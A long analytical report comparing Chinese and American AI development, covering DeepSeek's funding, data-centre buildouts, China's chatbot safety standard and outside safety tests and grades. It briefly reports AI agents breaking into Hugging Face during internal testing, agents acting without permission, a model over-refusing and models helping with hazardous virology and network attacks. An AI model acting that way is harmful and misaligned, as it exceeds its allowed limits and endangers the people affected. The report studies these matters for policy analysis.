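R1 is poor evidence for state planning. Planners did not pick DeepSeek or buy shares in it in advance, and before 2026 the Big Fund had not publicly backed any Chinese developer of large language models. Beraja and colleagues found that when an AI company has both government and private investors, the government usually invests first. But DeepSeek had private money three years before the state bought in, and by then the company was already famous.

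It also goes too far to say that DeepSeek succeeded in spite of the Chinese state. The best evidence for that view is the failed training run on Huawei chips, if the report is right that officials encouraged the attempt. But the US government, not China's, cut off the supply of advanced Nvidia chips, and DeepSeek could then turn to a domestic chip industry that the Chinese state had been financing for a decade. Like other Chinese laboratories, it could also hire from state universities and buy plentiful electricity.

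Zhang defends a more limited version of the planning argument, which she calls "platform state capitalism". On this view, the state manages companies much as Alibaba or Apple manages a digital platform, drawing them in with incentives and then setting rules for how they work together. The investment in DeepSeek would encourage it to design models for Chinese chips, creating demand for the chips and leading other developers to use them. But DeepSeek had already adapted V4 for Huawei before the AI fund invested, which fits poorly with part of this account. The state may have influenced that decision by other means, but American export controls alone gave DeepSeek a strong reason to make it.

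DeepSeek's next large training run could provide better evidence. In its paper on V4, DeepSeek estimated that the model was three to six months behind the leading American ones. If it trained a successor entirely on Chinese chips without falling further behind, the state's long investment in chips would deserve much of the credit. If it fell a year behind, Liang's investors would have reason to ask how much the move to Huawei had set the company back.

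R1's success is also only weak evidence that wealthy founders choose AI projects better than officials do. Liang had money, chips and an interest in AI at the right moment, and people know his name because DeepSeek succeeded. A fair comparison would include the laboratories that other rich founders funded and quietly closed.

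## Planned computing centres in China and the American data-centre boom

In 2022 the Chinese government launched "East Data, West Computing", a programme that tried to plan where the country's data centres go by building them in the interior, where electricity is cheap, for users near the coast. In the United States, companies mostly decide for themselves where to build, and four of them together expect to spend more than $720 billion in 2026 on data centres and other long-lived assets. If Hayek was right about what planners can know, the Chinese programme should have put many computers in the wrong place.

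### Eight hubs and the promise of cheap power

When the programme began, about 80% of China's computing was in the east and 70% of its renewable energy in the west. The state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), chose eight regions as hubs. *"Eastern Data, Western Compute" is Fake* points out that only four are remote: Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia. The other four are the areas around Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou-Shenzhen and Chengdu-Chongqing. Sixth Tone reports that the NDRC expected the whole plan to cost as much as 400 billion yuan ($56 billion).

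The NDRC argued that electricity can make up 70% of a data centre's operating costs. But operating costs exclude the building and the chips, which cost far more. Irene and Nick cite an estimate that electricity is only about 5% of the total cost of a 400-megawatt centre over three years. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* reports that solar power costs as little as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour in the west and up to 0.43 yuan in parts of the east. Moving west could therefore cut the electricity bill by more than half but the total cost by less than 3%, a saving that one extra month of idle chips would cancel.

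Most builders stayed close to the big cities. A 2025 list from a research institute under the industry ministry ranks Hebei, Guangdong and Jiangsu as the provinces with the most computing, followed by Guizhou and Inner Mongolia. The first three are in or next to the eastern hubs, so the builders followed part of the plan.

### Builders, landlords and vouchers

*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that state-owned telecom companies own about a third of China's data-centre capacity, down from more than half in the 2010s. The largest user is ByteDance, the private company behind TikTok, which occupies about a fifth of the total and rents nearly all of that share. UDN's *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶* estimates that ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu will together spend about $100 billion on data centres and other assets in 2026, up from $35 billion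 in 2024. Much of China's computing therefore serves private demand, despite the national plan.

Local governments offered builders subsidies and tax relief. Shaanxi, which the NDRC had not chosen as a hub, built 22 large data centres in the hope of becoming one. In a review of procurement documents, Reuters found that state investment in computing centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion ($3.4 billion) in 2024. The industry ministry had licensed at least 7,000 centres by June 2025, according to the same report, carried by Malay Mail (2025).

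Since 2023, local governments have also subsidised users through compute vouchers, which pay part of a smaller firm's bill for rented computing. Unlike construction subsidies, vouchers benefit only data centres that attract customers. This advantage shrinks if the vouchers are valid only at local centres. The Strategist reports that Beijing, Shanghai and Chengdu offer better terms than most western cities, so vouchers have also worked against the move west.

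### How much stands idle

Nobody has published a reliable national figure for idle capacity in China's computing centres. Four people in the industry told Reuters in 2025 that centres were using about 20–30% of their capacity. AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) repeats a claim from Chinese news outlets that up to 80% of newly built capacity was unused. These estimates roughly agree, but both may come from the same industry hearsay. An older report, The Star's *Tech war* (2024), puts utilisation of privately held servers below 5%, but that figure covers ordinary processors, so it is weak evidence about AI chips.

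The word "used" also has several meanings. In Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026), Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, distinguishes three rates: how much equipment operators have installed, how much they have assigned to customers, and how much is steadily doing useful work. At one centre more than 20 kilometres outside a western city, according to a state newspaper, operators had filled less than half of the racks, and the installed servers were less than 30% busy. The centre was therefore doing less than 15% of the work it had room for, while costing over 30 million yuan a year to run.

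By 2026 China also had a shortage of advanced chips, caused by the growing use of models and agents, while older and weaker chips sat underused, according to *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026). Idle servers in Gansu are little help to a laboratory that needs thousands of identical modern chips connected to one another. A Tencent manager told the conference where Zheng spoke that demand was growing three times as fast as supply.

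### Why the centres did not fit the demand

As with the guidance funds, local officials gained from quick growth whether or not anyone needed the computing. A project manager told Reuters that investors and local governments expected the government and state-owned companies to become customers. President Xi Jinping later asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles, and criticised officials who invest hastily and leave debts behind. Guizhou, often the programme's showpiece, has not made a profit on its data-centre expansion.

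Many of the remote sites also lacked fast fibre-optic connections, and a 2021 industry report found that 87.5% of data-centre staff were in north, east and south China. Critics blame latency as well, the delay while data travels, and many western centres missed the programme's target of at most 20 milliseconds by 2025. Such delays matter a great deal for financial trading, but someone who waits several seconds for a chatbot's answer would hardly notice another 20 milliseconds. For AI work, poor connections and a shortage of staff explain the sites' problems more convincingly than latency does.

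Demand also shifted from training models to running them, which is called inference. Training can be done far from users, but it needs a large cluster of closely linked chips. Inference needs smaller groups of chips, preferably near users, and demand for it varies with the time of day. Some hubs in western China had mainly general-purpose processors, which suit neither job well. Others mixed Nvidia chips with Chinese ones such as Huawei's Ascend, and engineers usually have to adapt software written for one before it runs efficiently on the other.

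### Attempts to stop duplication

In early 2025 the NDRC began a national review of data centres. It scrutinised projects planned after 20 March more closely and banned local governments from taking part in small computing projects. One person familiar with the review told Reuters that new projects would need a signed customer and a minimum rate of use, conditions a cautious private lender might also set. More than 100 projects had fallen through in the previous 18 months, compared with 11 in all of 2023.

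The government has also restated that data centres should reach at least 60% utilisation, and ruled out new large ones in cities where existing centres run below 50%. An official trying to meet these rules could count reserved servers as used, but that would be harder under Zheng's measure of useful work.

The industry ministry and three state telecom companies are trying to use the spare capacity by connecting the centres, so that a customer can order computing without knowing where it comes from or which chips provide it. They aim to standardise the connections by 2028. In September 2026 the ministry announced that it could monitor computing power nationwide, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). Monitoring can identify idle centres, but their chips must still be made to work with customers' software.

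Meanwhile, the central government plans to build much more. Under a draft plan that Bloomberg reported in June 2026, it would spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a network of data centres, mostly run by China Mobile and China Telecom. The Insider's *Китай потратит $295 млрд на сеть дата-центров, чтобы вытеснить Nvidia* reports that most of the money would come from government borrowing and state funds. In September the industry ministry published a plan for 3.8 trillion yuan of investment by 2030 in all information infrastructure, including mobile networks. eHangzhou's *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030* (2026) lists "moderate overcapacity" among the plan's aims. This probably translates a common Chinese planning phrase for building somewhat ahead of demand, which would mean the ministry is deliberately accepting some idle capacity.

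### Four American companies and $730 billion

American technology companies are also building ahead of demand, with far more money. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the four largest companies' forecasts of their 2026 capital spending, which covers buildings, chips and other long-lived assets.

| Company | January forecast ($ billion) | October forecast ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
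| Alphabet (Google) | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | Over 140 (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | Over 640 | 720–740 |

The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. At that rate, they spend as much in a day and a half as all the Chinese state procurement Reuters found for 2024, although its review probably missed some projects. The proposed Chinese network would cost about $59 billion a year, roughly a twelfth of what the four companies are spending, but construction is cheaper in China and the figure excludes spending by private firms such as Alibaba.

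The companies have paid for most of this from their own operations so far. In the first nine months of 2026, those operations brought in $498 billion, and the companies spent $496.7 billion on property and equipment, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. A year earlier they had $144 billion left over. Alphabet and Meta have stopped buying back their own shares, after spending more than $66 billion on buybacks in the same months of 2025. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and the software company Oracle also issued $218 billion of bonds, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

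The capital spending figures leave out some of the cost. Meta is paying 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, which it will rent when they open in 2028 and 2029. Other investors must provide the remaining $33 billion or so. By the end of September, Alphabet had promised $924 billion of future purchases, plus $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not yet begun. Together these equal about two years of its revenue.

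### Is America building too much?

The best evidence against overbuilding is that customers are waiting for computing capacity. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in October that demand still exceeded supply. Revenue had grown 48% in a year at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, and had more than doubled at Google Cloud. Microsoft cut its spending forecast by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

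Investors are less sure that demand will pay for the construction. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% after its October results, partly because growth in its search business had slowed. The fall erased about $500 billion of market value. Over the past year Amazon spent $42.4 billion more than its operations brought in. Bank of America expects the big cloud companies' capital spending to reach as much as $1.16 trillion in 2027, which would leave them about $163 billion short of cash.

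Full data centres today are weaker evidence of demand in 2029. Some of the largest customers, including Anthropic, which has long contracts, are AI laboratories that pay partly with investors' money. If investors stopped funding them, demand could fall quickly, and the chips would lose value while idle. Alphabet expects its servers to last six years, so two idle years would waste a third of a server's useful life. The buildings last much longer, and a later owner could fill them with newer chips.

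A commentary in Caixin Global argues that some apparent overinvestment may be good for society, because an overexcited stock market makes up for the underinvestment that Arrow described. The author wants Chinese state money to do the same, even if some projects are duplicated. But Arrow was writing about research, and his argument fits data centres poorly, because companies share discoveries much more easily than chips and an idle centre in the wrong place benefits nobody.

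### Speed, power and losses compared

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre capacity in 2026 | Over 24 gigawatts | About 56 gigawatts |
| Main delay | Supply of advanced chips | Grid connections and equipment |
| Electricity generated in 2025 | 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours | About 4.4 trillion kilowatt-hours |
| Use of capacity | Advanced chips scarce, many older centres largely idle | Customers waiting at Microsoft |
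| Who loses if demand disappoints | Local governments, state companies and their lenders, private landlords and technology firms | Shareholders, bondholders and investors in leased centres |

China builds individual data centres quickly. Everlyn and colleagues report that a 100-megawatt centre routinely takes less than 12 months, with few of the power shortages, labour shortages and protests that slow American projects. An analyst of Chinese technology told Fortune (2025) that people in China regard electricity for data centres as a "solved problem". In advanced economies, new transmission lines can take four to eight years, according to The Straits Times' *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*. The United States still has more than twice China's capacity, so China's fast construction has not made up for America's head start and greater spending.

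Losses would reach people differently in the two countries. If American demand collapsed, shareholders would lose first, including pension savers, who own many of the shares. For investors who own data centres leased to companies like Meta, losses would depend on how long the tenants had committed to pay. In China, a city that owns an empty centre has to keep paying for it with public money unless the central government steps in. If cities expect such a rescue, they have what Kornai called a soft budget constraint.

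### How much do chip controls explain?

Export controls make Chinese data centres rely more on domestic chips. According to Goldman Sachs figures cited by UDN, these chips do only 10–30% as much computing as imported ones for the same electricity, and each unit of computing costs two to four times as much to install. Their lower efficiency offsets much of China's advantage in having plentiful electricity. Since November 2025 the government has subsidised up to half the power bills of data centres that use domestic chips.

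A rough calculation separates the effect of China's worse chips from the effect of its having fewer data centres. The United States has about 2.3 times as much data-centre capacity as China, measured in gigawatts. It has about five times as much AI computing, with 75% of the world total against China's 15%, according to Caixin Global's *The U.S.-China AI Competition Has Entered Deep Waters* (2026). Each American gigawatt therefore provides a little over twice as much AI computing as each Chinese one. If China had equally good chips in its existing centres, the American lead would shrink to about 2.3 to one. These estimates come from different sources, and many data centres do little AI work, so the result is approximate.

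The controls probably also explain some of the remaining gap, because companies build fewer data centres when they can't fill them. Goldman Sachs found that Chinese customers were moving into new space more slowly than expected, partly because chips were scarce. But Chinese companies also have less money to spend, and weak domestic demand and cheaper labour give them less reason to invest in AI. The Chinese government has made the shortage worse by favouring domestic suppliers, which would provide at least 80% of the technology for the proposed national network. By June 2026 the American government had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to about ten Chinese companies, but none of the chips had arrived.

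Export controls made it harder to fix officials' mistake of building data centres far from customers and staff, though they did not cause it. Centres bought whatever chips they could get, and the resulting mixture is now difficult to combine into one network. Chinese laboratories also have more computing power than the shortage inside China would suggest. Everlyn and colleagues report that Chinese companies rent hundreds of thousands of AI chips from Western cloud providers, in addition to the data centres they lease abroad.

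### Computing for safety work

The American companies are building data centres for paying customers and their own products, and Bloomberg's report on the Chinese network lists health care, transport and city government as intended uses. Neither building programme is primarily for safety research, and when chips are scarce, outside safety researchers have to outbid commercial users for them.

China's idle centres could help with safety testing. Many safety tests consist of putting thousands of questions to a finished model and recording its answers. These tests can run overnight, on small groups of chips, far from any user, so remote centres in western China are better suited to them than to most commercial work. A province could give universities and independent testers vouchers to run tests there. The model would have to be able to run on the centre's chips, and its developer would have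 to trust the operator not to copy it.

A company with unused chips can come under pressure to release a model early, much as Anthropic could because of its fixed bills, even though money already spent on a data centre has no bearing on whether the model is safe. Suppose a company owns $60 billion of servers that last six years. They lose about $2.5 billion of value every three months. If the company delays a model for three months and the servers sit idle, it gets nothing for that loss. If other customers are waiting, it can rent the servers out and lose very little. The pressure to release early is therefore fairly weak during a shortage of computing power and much stronger when demand falls, which is also when companies have less money for safety. Companies that borrowed to build would feel this pressure most, because lenders expect payment on time.

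In China, the 60% rule puts pressure on data-centre operators as well as AI developers. An operator that has to fill its racks has little reason to ask what a large customer is training. Officials could reduce this risk by not counting a training run towards the target until the customer shows that it meets national safety rules.

Large data centres are easier to oversee than small, scattered ones, because a training run that needs tens of thousands of chips is hard to hide. An American regulator looking for the largest runs could start with a handful of cloud companies. Some of these companies also develop models or own shares in laboratories, so the regulator could not rely on their reports alone. China has over 60 major operators, but a national network that assigned computing jobs could give officials a single place to look. It would also let them cut off a laboratory for political reasons.

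The industry ministry appears to monitor computing centres mainly to find spare capacity. A record that 20,000 chips were busy for two months would suggest that someone was training a large model, but would not show whether the model was dangerous. To find that out, inspectors would need access to the developer and its test results. Inspectors would also miss Chinese companies' training runs on chips rented abroad unless the foreign cloud providers reported them.

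## China's safety rules, and safety tests of Chinese and American models

In China, a company must test a chatbot before offering it to the public, and the government decides much of what the tests cover. American laboratories mostly design their own tests. Even so, Chinese laboratories get lower grades in a prominent international comparison of safety practices, for reasons that may have little to do with who funds them.

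### What a company must do before launch

In July 2023, seven Chinese government agencies issued the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which remain the main rules for chatbots. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades AI companies on safety, Chinese law requires a company, before launch, to record where its training data came from, assess the security of its service and file its algorithm with the authorities. The company must also label the content its chatbot generates and make the chatbot refuse certain requests.

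Regulators can fine a company up to 50 million yuan (about $7.5 million) or 5% of its turnover. They can also suspend the service, remove it from app stores or revoke the company's licence, and serious cases can lead to prison. A rich company could easily pay a 50 million yuan fine, but losing access to the Chinese market would be a severe punishment.

These rules apply mainly when a company offers a service to the public, so they may never apply to a laboratory that uses a model only internally. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested inside OpenAI, so a check before public launch would have come too late.

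Labelling shows what a binding rule can achieve. Chinese companies must visibly mark AI-generated content that could mislead people, and must embed hidden data identifying the provider in each file. The Future of Life Institute lists all three Chinese companies in the index as labelling their content, but it cites the legal requirement rather than a check of each product. Of the five American companies, only Google marks its models' text in a way that software can detect. OpenAI has developed a method but has not released it.

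### A test with 31 risks

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, sets out the detailed tests. It took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is officially voluntary, but regulators use it to judge whether a company has met the binding rules, so a company that ignores it may not get permission to launch.

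The standard divides 31 risks into five groups. A company has to write at least 2,000 test questions, with a minimum number for each risk.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | Calls to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the national image, promotion of terrorism | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Bias over ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 50 |
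| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaking trade secrets | 20 |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Harm to physical or mental health, defamation, invasion of privacy | 20 |
| Poor answers in sensitive services | 2 | Badly wrong or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so the company can choose what the other 870 are about. It must update the questions every month. In the test, people mark the model's answers to at least 1,000 of the questions, and software marks answers to at least 1,000. In each set, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The test covers the model's answers before any separate filter removes harmful ones. This matters most for open-weight models, which people can run without the filter.

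Two further sets of questions, with at least 500 in each, test when the model refuses to answer. The first contains questions it should refuse, and the second contains questions it should answer. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each set, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those drawn from the first and no more than 5% of those drawn from the second. The second set must include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse to talk about China at all.

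Training data must also pass checks. A company may not use a source if more than 5% of the material from it is illegal or "unhealthy". After filtering, at least 96% of the items that people check and 98% of those that software checks must be acceptable.

The 90% pass mark covers all the risks together, so a model can pass while failing every question on one of them. If a company's 2,000 questions include 50 about promoting terrorism, a model could give harmful answers to all 50 and still score 97.5%, provided its other answers were acceptable. It could fail every question on four risks with 50 questions each and still pass. The refusal test is stricter, but if 20 of its 500 questions covered one risk, a model could fail all 20 and still score 96%. An average like this may be good enough for rude or biased answers, but it is a poor measure for instructions that could kill thousands of people,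 because an attacker may need only one good answer.

Companies also might not follow the whole standard. Its American translators doubt that officials can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so often. For example, users should need no more than four clicks to opt out of having their conversations used for training. The Future of Life Institute reports that Alibaba offers no way to opt out, although the institute relies on a 2025 company document that may predate the standard.

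### Political control and catastrophic risks

None of the 31 risks is about biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model that escapes human control. An answer explaining how to make a dangerous virus might count as a threat to national security or public health, but a company can pass without including any questions about viruses. According to the Future of Life Institute, no national rule or standard in China explicitly covers these frontier risks or explains how to assess them.

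A model can also be heavily censored without being safe in this sense. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI. In Chinese, the model was about as censored as a version of DeepSeek's R1, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested, but it was relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. The company may have concentrated on the answers Chinese regulators were most likely to check, although differences in the training data could also explain the pattern.

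Chinese officials have begun to write about more extreme dangers, but mostly in documents that bind nobody.

| Document | What it says about extreme risks | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, government guidance | Companies should test regularly, including for loss of control; warns about knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons | Nobody |
| Shanghai's draft standard for testing large models | Lists malicious software, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication | Nobody; it would be voluntary even when final |
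| Draft national standard on alignment | Sets out how to evaluate a model's alignment | Nobody yet |
| Shenzhen's AI regulation (2022) | High-risk uses need an assessment in advance, but the risks are not specified | Companies under Shenzhen's authority, which excludes DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai |

The Shanghai draft lists several dangers but requires tests for only one, cyberattacks. Evaluators would check how far a model helps with them, for instance by writing malicious code or phishing emails, or by cracking passwords. The draft requires no similar test for biological weapons or self-replication. Even so, Chinese companies often comply with drafts before they become law to stay in regulators' favour, and the Future of Life Institute expects national standards on frontier risks to follow.

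DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) have not published safety frameworks of their own. The index's reviewers gave some credit for signing shared safety commitments, though one of them dismissed these as "generic". American companies have published far more, but they can change what they publish. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, have weakened or dropped promises to pause development.

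Some American states now require part of this disclosure. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. Outsiders can therefore learn something about how an American laboratory tests for weapons risks, even if its managers would rather keep that private. In China, a company may have told regulators a lot about its model without publishing any of it.

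### Promoting and policing the same companies

The Chinese government wants the country to be at the forefront of AI by 2030, and it also wants to control what chatbots tell the public. Officials who control AI too strictly could slow the companies they rely on. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) finds that local governments usually respond by funding companies that support national goals and applying oversight selectively. Similarly, a company that breaks a city's AI regulations is more likely to lose subsidies, compute vouchers or access to data than to pay a fine.

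Companies also help write the rules. Organisations that drafted the national standard include DeepSeek, Baidu, MiniMax and the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Huawei, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Engineers at these companies know how models fail, which should make the tests more realistic, but the companies also have an interest in tests their own models can pass.

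Angela Huyue Zhang worries that a government may go easy on companies it partly owns. This worry applies most clearly to local officials. Suppose a city fund owns 10% of a chatbot company, and a city inspector finds a serious flaw. Suspending the service would reduce the value of the city's shares and might also reduce local jobs and tax revenue, so the mayor would have several reasons to give the company more time.

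But the city would have most of those reasons even if it owned no shares. Cheng and Lim find that the state usually holds a minority stake in AI companies. It influences big decisions through board seats or special shares, while the founders run the business. National regulators can also punish a company without owning any part of it, and their 2021 campaign against big technology firms suggests they will sometimes accept heavy losses for investors. Cheng and Lim describe these relationships but don't measure their effects. A better test of Zhang's argument would compare how quickly regulators act on similar violations by companies with and without state shareholders.

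### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. In 2025 it tested several DeepSeek models and found that they trailed American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. NIST published the results with a statement from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who described the work as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and promised continued American leadership. His department tests foreign models while promoting their American competitors, which is a good reason to check CAISI's methods and look for other estimates.

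CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. DeepSeek's own estimate was three to six months. The two estimates differ by only two to five months, even though CAISI and DeepSeek have opposite interests. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* mentions estimates of a seven-month American lead over China in general.

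A less capable model is not necessarily less safe, and it may be less dangerous than a more capable one if their safeguards are equally weak. In July 2026, CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both the capability and the safeguards of Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model. They published the results as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

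The testers gave Kimi K3 two kinds of task. ExploitBench contains 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, and the model tries to turn each flaw into a working attack. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 computers. Breaking into the whole network requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Result | Kimi K3 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Most capable American models |
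|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws that let the model run its own code on the target | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 in 10 | – | 6 or 7 in 10 |

Kimi K3 was clearly weaker than the best American models, but its one complete attack shows that it can sometimes break into a small, badly defended network on its own. The simulated network was easier than most real ones, since nobody was defending it and setting off alarms had no penalty. The assessment was also preliminary. Moonshot's hosting of the model limited the testers to some of their usual tests, and ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely.

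Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure what those models could do, so they didn't compare what an ordinary user would get from each model. A hacker might get more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger American model that refused, especially as Moonshot planned to let anyone download Kimi K3 within days of the test.

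### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For its July 2026 index, it collected evidence about nine companies until 3 June and sent it to seven experts. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and current harms. Each expert graded some or all of the areas and chose how to weight the indicators. The institute then averaged the grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

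The index also includes results from outside benchmarks. HELM Safety, from Stanford University, has five tests for harmful answers, including biased ones. AIR-Bench uses 5,694 requests that a model should refuse. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) combines six tests, which cover lying under pressure, help with dangerous virology and resistance to attacks on agents.

| Company | Country | Overall grade (max. 4.3) | HELM Safety (max. 1) | AIR-Bench (max. 1) | CAIS (lower is better) |
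|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 42.3 |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.01 | – | – | 57.7 |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | – | – | – |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 54.5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 56.3 |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 47.1 |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 60.2 |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 69.3 |

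Meta's model had no benchmark scores. Google's averages on HELM Safety and AIR-Bench do not match the detailed scores published with them, so the table omits both averages. Alibaba's CAIS average covers only five of the six tests.

The American companies' overall grades average 1.78 and the Chinese companies' 0.74, a difference of about one point. The difference between the best and worst American companies is twice as large. A company's nationality therefore helps predict its grade, but much less than a reader would expect from the averages alone.

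The institute itself wants companies to do more about extreme risks, and two of the 37 indicators reward them for answering its survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. These two indicators can have only a small effect on the overall grades. The institute tried to treat Chinese companies fairly by giving the experts a summary of Chinese law for each area. One of the seven experts, Yi Zeng, leads a safety institute in Beijing, but the individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether he judged the Chinese companies differently.

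Chinese models do better on the benchmarks than in the grades. Alibaba's Qwen has the highest score on HELM Safety, and Z.ai's GLM has the highest on AIR-Bench. Both benchmarks give credit for refusing openly harmful requests, which Chinese companies have to train their models to do anyway. GLM may refuse too much, since it scored only 0.46 on a part of HELM Safety that also measures helpfulness. On another benchmark, TrustLLM, the Chinese and American models scored about the same, with Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.62, Qwen at 0.60, and GPT-5.5 and GLM both at 0.58.

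Chinese models do much worse when the questions are about weapons. One CAIS test consists of requests for expert help with hazardous virology, and its scores appear to be the share of questions each model answered instead of refusing. DeepSeek V4 answered all of them, Qwen 99.5% and GLM 98.4%. These results fit a national standard that does not cover biological weapons. But Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also answered 99.5%, and GPT-5.5 answered 84%. Only Claude (42%) and xAI's Grok (44%) answered fewer than half, so market funding does not guarantee good protection either.

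### Why Chinese laboratories get lower grades

Much of the index depends on what companies publish. All three Chinese companies got an F for risk assessment, largely because they had released few or no results from tests for dangerous abilities. They may have run tests but kept the results private or reported them only to regulators. The Future of Life Institute admits that it often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice. Z.ai and Alibaba did better on current harms, where benchmarks and known incidents count for more. Both got a C-, ahead of Meta with a D- and xAI with an F.

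Mistral, a European company, resembles DeepSeek in that it releases its best models openly and trails the American leaders. It got the lowest grade of all, which suggests that a laboratory can rank near the bottom without any direction from the Chinese state.

Releasing models openly probably lowers a company's grade, but it can't be the only factor. Alibaba keeps its most capable model closed, yet its overall grade is almost the same as that of Z.ai, which releases its best model openly.

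A laboratory with less capable models also has less reason to pay for the most demanding tests, but this excuse weakens as its models improve. Kimi K3's successful network attack suggests that Chinese laboratories can no longer use it to justify forgoing such tests for cyberattacks.

Money also matters, because the experts apply the same standards to companies of every size and American laboratories can afford larger safety teams. But some of the measures missing at Chinese companies are cheap. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new way around its protections against biological misuse, and OpenAI has offered $25,000 for a similar one. The institute found no public scheme of this kind at DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai, though DeepSeek could easily afford one after its 2026 funding rounds.

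State ownership explains very little in DeepSeek's case, because the institute stopped collecting evidence around the time the company got its first known state shareholder.

The three Chinese companies also differ from one another, though they must follow the same national rules. Z.ai was the only one of the three to answer the institute's survey, and it admitted commissioning no outside tests before releasing its model. Alibaba published more than the others about its models' tendency to misbehave, and reviewers thought the company responded properly when its AI agents acted without permission. DeepSeek gave the experts very little to assess, though it helped write the national standard.

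American companies differ even more. Reviewers praised Anthropic for its detailed safety framework and thorough tests, but found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. They also criticised xAI over reports that people had used Grok to produce sexual images of children. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), Meta and xAI were in the same lower group as the Chinese companies. Seven months later, Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth after publishing a fuller safety framework, while xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. Both companies were American and market-funded throughout, so their managers' decisions probably account for much of the change.

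### A public tester without the power to block a release

Arrow's case for public funding of research also applies to tests for dangerous abilities. The British government pays for some of these tests through AISI, which began in 2023 as a taskforce with an initial £100 million. AISI's staff do not depend on fees from laboratories, unlike some of the private firms that laboratories hire to test their models.

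AISI gets more access than an ordinary researcher. Anthropic let it test versions of Claude Opus 4.7 before release for cyberattack ability and signs of misalignment, and read the model's written reasoning. OpenAI gave it early access to GPT-5.5 for cyber tests and showed it unfinished safeguards, including the design of its monitoring system. For comparison, the Future of Life Institute found no public record of outside tests before release for DeepSeek's or Alibaba's latest models.

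This access depends on the companies' consent, and AISI has no legal power to stop a release. OpenAI reports that no outside tester had continuous access to a model for more than three weeks before launch. Testers need OpenAI's approval to publish results from before launch, but they can publish freely about tests they run after release. OpenAI also has the final say over what appears in its own safety report. AISI and CAISI sometimes prefer to keep their full findings private too, so taxpayers may not see the results of tests they paid for.

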